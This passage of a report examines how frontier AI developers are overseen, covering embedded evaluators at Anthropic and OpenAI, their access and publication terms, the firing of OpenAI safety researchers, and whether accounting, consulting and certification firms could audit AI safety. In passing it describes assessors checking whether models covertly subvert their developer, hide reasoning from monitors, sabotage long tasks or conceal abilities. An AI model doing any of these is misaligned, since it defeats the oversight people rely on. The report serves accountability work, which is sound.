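3. The third tier combines similar publication rights with access close to an employee's. METR is so far the only member.

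SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that disclosed the gap in the bioweapon filters. It has the most relevant expertise of the evaluators, but it currently needs Anthropic's consent to publish what it finds. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face and had signed up Faculty, Accenture's AI business, whose work it pays for.

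METR's position is much stronger because Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

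METR's staff also have no access to customer data, privileged material or model architecture. Excluding customer data is reasonable on privacy grounds, though it makes misuse harder to study. Excluding the architecture, the basic design of the model, could be more serious. METR has worried about models that reason without writing anything down, and a design change could make that easier.

Even a narrow right to redact can take a lot out of a report, as happened with METR's report on the speed-up of Anthropic's research. Even if readers know that evidence is missing, they have to trust METR about what it showed.

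Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The access may be similar, but banks are legally required to admit their inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and invited it in. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic expects evaluators to be competent and independent of the developer, for example by holding none of its shares. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic applies them to its own evaluators.

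### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a limited assignment. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. To do this, they will check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

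METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well each one scores. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. A second, broader assessment of the monitoring systems depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

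Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, an AI company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer. In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter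 asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. On this point, its position is similar to METR's at Anthropic.

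The rules on talking to staff are much tighter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

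Requiring confirmation is defensible, because a single employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a careful auditor would look for a second source anyway. The list of approved employees is harder to defend, because someone who believes a manager has hidden a failed test is unlikely to approach Apollo if the company will hear about the conversation beforehand.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

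On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November terms fell well short of this. The assessors' access was very narrow, only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of an assessor's team.

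Mowshowitz's more important criticism for auditing is that none of the four assignments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will study how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them, but nobody is checking, for example, whether executives approved the last release as the company's framework requires. He still considers all four organisations worthwhile choices, except perhaps for Goodfire's unusual role, and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily.

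OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

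The access is valuable, and few outsiders have ever been able to sample a frontier training run. But it is not "employee-like", because the evaluators cannot read Slack and need permission to talk to staff. The November agreements may be a first step towards what Altman promised, but they do not yet provide it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on staff conversations look more serious because six weeks earlier, around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

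Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

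Balesni's account is similar. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denies sharing any. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers' open letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before passing them on.

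OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They did not say what the researchers had done, explaining that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

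Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to dismiss people who mishandled confidential material, or it may have treated ordinary cooperation with METR as a breach. Either way, the effect on the remaining staff matters to an auditor. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sensitive information, and that two of them say it concerned contact with outside evaluators. Without a clear public explanation of what was prohibited, cautious employees will tell auditors less.

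Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which it ran with Redwood Research. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors.

### What METR is asking for

METR set out its own conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In its October writing on how to assess unreleased models, METR also asks for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment at OpenAI was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment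 METR had proposed.

Private interviews would make the biggest difference, because a company can prepare its documents for an auditor but has much less control over what a junior engineer will say when no manager is in the room. At OpenAI, Apollo's assessors will begin with a list of interviewees the company has chosen.

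## Could the Big Four accounting firms audit AI safety?

The four layers of the White House Accord closely resemble the way public companies check their accounts. Management runs internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor tests them, and a board committee reads the reports. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* calls this a familiar regulatory concept. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC built their businesses as outside auditors. Together they audit 51% of the companies that must file audited accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Aandeel big four op Amerikaanse controlemarkt stabiel* (2026). Deloitte has the most of these clients, with 926, and KPMG the fewest, with 639.

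The firms also have long experience checking whether a company followed its own procedures, which the evaluation nonprofits have rarely done. But the firms have a much weaker track record on the tasks that METR and its peers do best.

### What the firms sell now

In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC told the Financial Times that they were preparing services to check whether AI systems work as intended. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) gave self-driving cars and cancer-detection programs as examples of what they might check. PwC was already testing clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias. Kissin also warned that "assurance" had no fixed meaning in this market and could refer to light-touch advice or to a check against one particular law.

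EY and ACCA, an accountancy body, published a paper that divides AI assessments into three kinds, according to MY-CPE's *Why EY and ACCA say it’s time to audit AI*. Governance assessments examine the rules and internal controls around an AI system, conformity assessments check it against laws and standards, and performance assessments measure it against set metrics. EY also proposes independent attestations that trace data through a company's systems, and its *Assuring AI* discusses controls for clients that use AI in finance and accounting. Deloitte markets an AI governance framework called Trustworthy AI, and KPMG markets one called Trusted AI.

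Most of this work is for companies that use AI rather than those that build frontier models. A bank may want to know whether its chatbot gives customers the right interest rate, but it won't ask its accountants whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, announced the profession's newest product, a certification that also covers the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

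None of the four firms appears to have announced an engagement to audit a frontier developer's safety controls. No accounting firm is among the four assessors ITPro listed for OpenAI or the evaluators Anthropic has named. That could soon change, because the accord's signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. EY is already addressing company directors on the subject. Joe Link, who leads its assurance business in the Americas, co-wrote *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a November article on how boards can strengthen their oversight of AI.

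### How an attestation engagement works

If a developer hired one of these firms, the firm would probably perform an attestation engagement, in which an accountant gives a formal opinion on another party's claim. ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for claims about anything other than past financial information. American firms use the AICPA's attestation standards.

The best-known report issued under those US standards in the technology industry is the SOC 2, which covers a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide SOC 2 reports to business customers, so they know the process.

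A firm may accept an engagement only if suitable criteria exist for measuring the subject. The criteria have to be relevant, complete, free from bias, and precise enough for different accountants to reach similar conclusions. The client's management then usually makes a written claim, for instance that its safety controls met the criteria throughout 2026.

Next, the firm decides which errors or omissions would be material, meaning serious enough to influence the people who rely on the report. For financial accounts, auditors often start from a percentage of profit. Safety failures have no common unit like money, and one skipped test could matter more than fifty late signatures.

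The firm and the client also agree on a level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the firm gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, it does less work, often mainly interviews and analysis, and states only that it found nothing to suggest the claim was materially wrong. In either case, a developer could truthfully say it had obtained "independent assurance".

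The accountants gather evidence by inspecting records, watching controls operate, repeating some checks themselves and questioning staff. They can bring in a specialist for subjects they do not know, but they must be able to judge whether the specialist's work is good enough for their purpose, and they remain responsible for the opinion.

The firm then signs a report in which it approves the claim, approves it except for a stated problem, rejects it, or declines to give an opinion for lack of evidence. According to BusinessWorld's *What boards should demand from AI*, this formal opinion is what makes an internal review credible to outsiders. Signing the report also exposes the firm to professional discipline and possibly to lawsuits, depending on the contract and on who had a right to rely on the report. Accountants limit that exposure by restricting who may use some reports, including SOC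 2 reports, and often by capping their liability in the contract.

A firm can also carry out "agreed-upon procedures", in which it performs a list of checks and reports what it found without giving an opinion. That might suit a cautious firm auditing AI for the first time, but readers would have to interpret the findings themselves.

### Two opinions about the same tests

Suppose a developer's framework requires 12 tests before each release, and the company released 25 models and updates in a year. There should be 300 test results.

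An accountant could give an opinion on whether the company ran all 300 tests. The parties would first have to define "ran", for example as completing each test before release on the version of the model the company released. The auditor would take the list of releases from deployment records, since a list from the safety team might leave out a release that skipped its tests. The auditor would then match each release to dated results and compare the identifying codes of the tested and released models.

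With only 300 test records, the firm can and should check them all rather than a sample, which is how accountants usually keep such work affordable. If one test is missing and the auditor checks 60 at random, there is an 80% chance of overlooking it. A single missing invoice seldom matters to a large company's accounts, but the missing test could be the one for biological weapons. After a full check, the firm could sign a useful reasonable-assurance opinion, although it would not cover the quality of the tests.

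If a developer claims that its tests were good enough to detect dangerous capabilities, the accountant needs a criterion for "good enough". One possible criterion is that the tests should reveal anything a skilled team could get the model to do in a month. Checking that would require giving such a team the model for a month. But nobody has agreed how skilled the team should be or how hard it should try, and a new technique could overturn its findings soon after the accountant signs the report. Without better criteria, the firm should decline the engagement or ask the developer to make a narrower claim.

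The narrower claim could be misleading. Management might define adequate tests as those that follow the company's own protocol. The accountant could verify that the tests did so and sign an opinion that has a more impressive title than the first but covers little more. An accountant should reject criteria that would mislead readers, but someone on the team must understand capability testing well enough to notice a weak protocol.

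The accord signatories' minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, according to CNA, and could serve as criteria for an attestation. But if those standards require monitoring to catch a certain share of dangerous behaviour, the accountant will need a way to measure how much the monitoring missed.

Pragasen Morgan, EY's technology risk leader in the UK, told Kissin in mid-2025 that the firm was "quite a way away" from giving unequivocal assurance of an AI model. He explained that models change over time and do not always react in the same way to the same situation, and he thought that the other three firms were not ready either. Little that the firms have published since then suggests they have solved the problem.

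### What the firms are competent to test

The Big Four are better prepared to check compliance with procedures than to do an auditor's other four tasks. For example, an ordinary controls audit might have found the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. The firms also have large cybersecurity practices, which give them some of the expertise needed to test who can access a model's weights.

The firms' case for doing the other tasks depends on more general skills. In EY's *AI assessments* (2025), Lee White, chief executive of the International Federation of Accountants, argues that accountants are already equipped to evaluate systems, interpret data, apply consistent frameworks and exercise sound judgement. His argument is reasonable for many business systems, and some of these skills would help at a frontier developer. An accountant could have spotted the changed answers in Anthropic's staff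 survey, but would probably not have thought to ask METR's question about training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

All four firms use AI agents in their auditing, according to AB magazine's *Audit's not-so-secret agents*. EY's platform serves about 160,000 audits a year, and the firm expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028. EY's staff will presumably learn a lot about the mistakes agents make with accounts, but they will learn less about whether an agent would sabotage its developer or how to bring out an ability that a model appears to lack. The firms can afford to hire people who can test for those things, but the recruits would then provide the expertise, while the firm would contribute mainly its name and procedures.

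Deloitte's Australian firm used AI carelessly in a 2025 review of a system for automatically penalising welfare recipients, carried out under a government contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

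The episode is weak evidence about Deloitte's ability to test a frontier model, but more troubling evidence about its quality control. Nobody at Deloitte properly completed the elementary step of checking that the sources existed before the report went out. Rudge could catch the errors because the report was public, but no outside academic will be able to check a safety opinion this way if it depends on confidential evidence. Germer (2026) argues in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* that recent failures by large firms to control AI hallucinations (invented facts) support wider doubts about AI in auditing.

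### The firms' record in financial audits

The best public measure of the firms' core work comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator that Congress created after the Enron scandal. Each year it inspects a selection of the largest firms' audits. Its most serious category of finding, Part I.A, covers audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The latest results came out in August 2026, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the following rates.

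| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| All four | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each firm in 2025, choosing most because they seemed risky, so the rates probably overstate how often the firms' audits are deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* against using the results to rank firms or compare years. The PCAOB (2026) also notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

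The improvement in 2025 was so large that George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts it. EY had 18 deficient audits out of 64 in one year and three out of 64 the next, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 6,000. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB may have become more lenient, since the SEC has cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members.

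Kramer also notes that EY's report came two months after the first two, whereas all four reports carried the same date the previous year. He suggests this could mean that EY persuaded the PCAOB to drop some findings. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of decisions about its report. He admits that his explanations are speculative. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but the inspectors could also have changed how they chose audits. He also complained that the PCAOB had not explained the improvement. In October it published a staff report describing better audit quality across a broad range of firms, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026).

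Even if the improvement is real, the earlier figures are a reason for caution about AI safety audits. As recently as 2023, about a quarter of the inspected audits lacked enough evidence. The firms had detailed standards and decades of practice for those audits, and would have neither for their first AI safety opinions.

### Business with the developers

All four firms have commercial ties to AI developers or to the companies that sell their models:

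- PwC announced in May 2024 that it would become OpenAI's largest business customer and the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise.
- Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff.
- KPMG has a deal to provide Claude to its whole workforce of about 276,000.
- EY has a Microsoft Copilot programme worth more than $1 billion and covering over 400,000 staff. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and has built much of Copilot on its models.

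The KPMG and EY figures come from Rework (2026), a software vendor's blog that relays reporting by Fortune and others. The blog also lists PwC among the firms adopting Claude and estimates that about 1.1 million people at Deloitte, KPMG and PwC would have access by September 2026. EY also runs its audit platform's agents on Microsoft's cloud and AI products, according to *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network* (Bramwell, 2026).

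Buying a developer's software is a less serious tie than reselling it, because the auditor is paying the developer. It could still make the auditor reluctant to report a problem. If KPMG found that Claude's safeguards were badly flawed, it would have to explain why it had given Claude to its entire workforce. Reselling is worse because the firm earns more when customers trust the product. The firms' consulting arms also earn fees from helping other companies adopt AI, and an alarming safety report could reduce demand for that work. These ties are hard to reconcile with the AI researchers' open letter on evaluators' commercial ties.

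The firms also audit some of the developers' accounts. EY audited Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta in 2024, according to their annual reports. PwC audits Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies then and did not file such reports. With only four firms of this size, a developer that rules out its financial auditor, its consultants and anyone who resells its models may have none left.

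### Would US independence rules apply?

The SEC prohibits a public company's auditor from owning shares in the client, charging a fee that depends on the result, keeping the client's books or carrying out management functions, which include ongoing monitoring. The auditor also cannot have a direct business relationship with the client, such as jointly marketing a product, though it may buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. PwC would therefore have great difficulty auditing OpenAI's accounts for a stock market listing while reselling OpenAI's software.

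These rules govern audits of financial statements and would not normally apply to a voluntary safety audit. The firm would instead have to follow the AICPA's code, which also requires independence from the company whose claim the accountant examines but restricts other work less. A firm can generally sell that company consulting services that the auditor of its financial statements could not, as long as they do not relate to the subject of the attestation. Some limits on joint business also depend on whether the arrangement is material to the accounting firm. The Big Four are so large that a resale agreement could be quite profitable without being material.

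Because EY audits Alphabet's accounts, it already has to meet the SEC's independence rules for Alphabet. Those rules would allow EY to give a separate opinion on Google's safety controls if Alphabet's audit committee approved, but not to run the monitoring for Google. EY might then face tighter restrictions than a rival that resold Google's AI products but did not audit Alphabet. A developer could avoid this problem by writing the SEC's standard into its contract with any safety auditor.

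### Are accountants more accountable?

The firms can argue that independence rules are only part of what keeps them honest. The profession also has standards for evidence, quality control systems and ways to discipline members who break the rules. A partner who signs a false opinion can lose the right to practise, and people who relied on it may be able to sue the firm. By contrast, nobody needs a licence to evaluate an AI model, and METR chooses its own grading scheme. Corporate Board Member's *Building Trust In AI* presents the Center for Audit Quality's view that investors, regulators and consumers need to know that AI is reliable and secure, and that auditors can help provide that confidence.

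The argument is a good one for financial audits, but much of the oversight behind them would not extend to AI safety audits. The PCAOB does not inspect voluntary attestations about AI safety. Other accountants would review that work under the AICPA's peer review programme, and they might know no more about frontier models than the firm they were reviewing. Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI assurance, wrote an article on the accord, *Schellman CEO* (2026), with the summary "Who audits the AI auditors?" A Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complains more bluntly that a state law requiring AI audits describes a profession that does not exist.

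Oversight of financial auditors has also weakened. US regulators began 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down by a third from 2024, and total penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026). The PCAOB imposed nearly all of its penalties before its chair resigned in July. By law, the PCAOB must also keep its inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, as it explains in its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026).

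Liability is harder to dismiss, because it would give a firm a financial reason to be careful even without a regulator watching. Morgan cited the size of the potential claims as one reason AI assurance would take time to develop. But a firm that fears a lawsuit can protect itself by testing more thoroughly or by promising less, and promising less is cheaper. It could sign an opinion that certain controls ran between two dates, without judging whether they were adequate, and restrict the report to the developer's board.

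## Could consultancies and certification firms do it?

Anthropic chose a consultancy, Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and announced the agreement on 18 September 2026. Accenture has about 799,000 staff and helps other companies adopt new technology. Certification firms and specialist testing companies are also candidates, and some already do smaller jobs for frontier developers. All of these firms depend on fees, as the Big Four do, but they differ in what else they sell and in how much losing a developer's business would hurt them.

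### What Accenture agreed to do

Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture finished buying in March 2026, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it includes evaluating and red-teaming models (trying to make them misbehave), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

Anthropic also said that embedded evaluators in general could verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments by watching models during training, following decisions about how it builds and releases them, and talking directly to staff. METR's reviews mostly leave out this compliance work, and none of OpenAI's four assessors is doing it, so Accenture could fill a gap. The work would suit consultants, who spend much of their time finding out how other companies operate. But Anthropic did not list compliance work among Accenture's tasks, and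 ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that exact details were "still being worked out".

By mid-October, Accenture's access looked more limited than the announcement suggested, because METR was the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that newer partners start with less access and less freedom to publish while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources they need. This is a sensible precaution, but if Accenture starts in the lowest tier, as SecureBio did, it will need Anthropic's approval to publish any findings.

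### What the billion dollars means

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said the money would go towards "building capacity in this area", while Accenture's press release refers more loosely to AI safety. Neither description commits a particular sum to evaluators at Anthropic. The investment is separate from the fee Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, and Accenture's press release doesn't disclose that fee.

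ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) puts the pledge at roughly $200 million a year from each side. That is about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of some $70 billion, but it is a very large sum for the evaluation field, nearly three times what donors committed to METR in its six-month fundraising drive. Accenture could afford to keep a standing team at every frontier developer, which would be very difficult for any of the nonprofits.

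Accenture's shares rose 6.65% around the announcement of the deal, according to ABC Money. Based on the earnings figures in the same article, that added more than $7 billion to the firm's market value. Share prices are a noisy measure, but the rise suggests that the association with Anthropic may be worth far more to Accenture than any fee for evaluating it.

### Faculty's testing record

In its press release, Accenture calls Faculty a recognised expert in testing and evaluating models for some of the world's leading AI labs. The release does not name the labs or include Faculty's findings. It also lists Faculty's work for government, defence and healthcare, including an early warning system for the UK's National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Faculty had also worked with UK AISI before Accenture bought the company.

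This record shows that Faculty can build serious AI systems and that demanding clients have trusted it, but it is weaker evidence that Faculty can judge whether a model is hiding its intentions. METR's published reviews show how it reasons and how it disagrees with a developer, and Faculty has no comparable series. Faculty may well have done excellent tests under confidentiality agreements, but outsiders have to rely largely on Accenture's word for that until Faculty publishes something about Anthropic.

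### A business partner as evaluator

Accenture was already one of Anthropic's most important commercial partners. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which was to train around 30,000 Accenture staff, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Amodei said tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and called this "our largest ever deployment". The companies also agreed to invest in a centre to design AI products for particular industries. They have since launched a joint cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI, and Accenture offers clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts".

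Accenture therefore earns money when its clients trust Claude. If its evaluators found that Claude sometimes sabotages long programming tasks, Accenture would have to publish a warning about a product that its own developers use every day and its consultants recommend to clients. The conflict reaches the firm's senior leadership, because Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, is also Accenture's chief technology officer.

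The AI researchers' open letter, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, came out on the day of the announcement. According to The Straits Times, besides the limit on other commercial business, the signatories want no frontier developer to own or govern an evaluator, or to make the evaluator's payment depend on its findings. Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business, but there is no sign that it breaks the other two.

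It is less clear whether Accenture passes Anthropic's own test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Clubic points out that Anthropic makes this demand while it is paying Accenture. Accenture is so large that it could lose Anthropic's fees without much trouble, so it is probably not "dependent" in the ordinary sense. But the test is too narrow, because a firm can have a strong interest in a partner's success even if it could survive without that partner.

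Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, it said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, as it had proposed in its June Advanced AI Framework. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Anthropic is paying because neither source exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but a different payer would solve only half the problem, because Accenture would still be selling Claude even if a government paid its fees.

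Accenture may have the same conflict with other developers, since the agreement is not exclusive and Anthropic expects Accenture to do similar work elsewhere. According to Asianet Newsable's *Accenture Expands Federal AI Push With Google's Gemini Agents*, Accenture and Google set up a joint business group for Google's Gemini models in September, for which Accenture promised 1,000 engineers, and Accenture's federal arm formed a partnership with OpenAI in May. Rival consultancies have similar ties. Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network*, for example, announces that Bain has become a "Global Premier" partner. Helping clients adopt AI is now a large part of these firms' work, so it may be hard to find a big consultancy with no stake in any frontier developer's success.

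Accenture could reduce the conflict by giving Faculty's evaluators a separate board, keeping their pay independent of Accenture's sales, and barring them from working on the Claude business. Its press release does not describe any such separation.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification firms usually avoid this problem, because their rules prevent them from advising a client on the management system they certify. BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification. UL Solutions is best known for testing the safety of electrical goods. The American firms Schellman and A-LIGN audit technology companies' security and privacy controls.

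Their main product for AI developers is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to govern its AI. The organisation decides which products and activities the system will cover. It then assesses the risks of its AI and the possible effects on individuals and society, and chooses controls to deal with them. The standard lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and incident reporting, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

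The certifier first reads the documents to see whether the system exists on paper, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow it. If the organisation passes, the certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The public usually sees only who holds the certificate and what it covers, while the detailed audit report stays private.

The standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or prescribe a test for measuring the danger. A certifier would check that a developer has a process for assessing biological weapons risk, that somebody is responsible for it, and that the company acts on the results. The certifier would not normally try to get the model to help with a weapon, or judge whether the developer's threshold for extra safeguards was too high. The certificate is therefore useful evidence for the most procedural of an auditor's five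 tasks, but provides little evidence about alignment or dangerous capabilities.

In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that Schellman had certified its AI management system under the standard. Four months later, the long gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters began, so a customer who took the certificate as proof that the safeguards were running everywhere would have been wrong. The gap does not show that Schellman did its job badly, because certifiers work from samples and the standard does not require them to trace every route by which people reach a model.

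UL Solutions' engineers traditionally examine the product itself, which is closer to testing an AI model than a management audit is. They can do this for a toaster because the industry agrees on what makes one safe, and toasters of the same design all behave in much the same way. There is no equivalent agreement yet for frontier AI, and developers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

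### Adding technical tests to an accountant's report

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering meant to combine both kinds of work. Desai describes it as pairing a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. The certification adds technical testing of the agents, repeated every quarter as the risks change.

This is an improvement on a management certificate because somebody tests the product. Quarterly retesting suits AI better than an annual visit, although a frontier developer may release several models between tests. AIUC's insurance business also gives it an unusual incentive. If AIUC certifies and insures an unreliable agent, it may have to help pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary certifier mainly risks its reputation.

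That incentive works best for losses an insurer can afford. AIUC can price the risk that a customer service agent will promise refunds the company does not owe, but no start-up could cover the cost of a pandemic. AIUC's certification is also meant for companies that want to show customers that their agents are safe to use. It would not reveal whether a developer had let an unreleased model operate freely inside its own research department. A frontier developer could buy the certification for a product, but its board should not treat that as the audit described in the White House Accord.

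### Firms that test models for a living

For-profit testing firms are closer to METR in skill but make their money more like Accenture. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, measures how much an AI model could help a hacker by having it attack simulated computer networks that the firm builds. OpenAI and Anthropic have cited its results in their system cards. Vals AI ranks models on professional work such as legal research, financial analysis and programming. It keeps many of its test questions private so that developers cannot train on the answers.

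Irregular's tests are much more relevant to a safety audit than Vals AI's rankings, which mostly measure how well a model does what its users want. Those rankings are useful to a law firm choosing a model. An auditor could borrow Vals AI's practice of keeping questions secret, which makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for the test.

Frontier developers are important customers for Irregular, and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI, helped lead its $80 million funding round in 2025. Vals AI depends less directly on the developers, because companies that use AI also want to compare models. But it has offered to license some of its private question sets, and developers are natural buyers.

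There are few possible clients. A specialist with five frontier developers as equal customers would lose a fifth of its income if one left, whereas the same loss would be negligible for Accenture. But a specialist that sells only tests has no reason to want the public to trust a particular model. A rule against financial dependence could exclude Irregular, while one against other commercial business would exclude Accenture.

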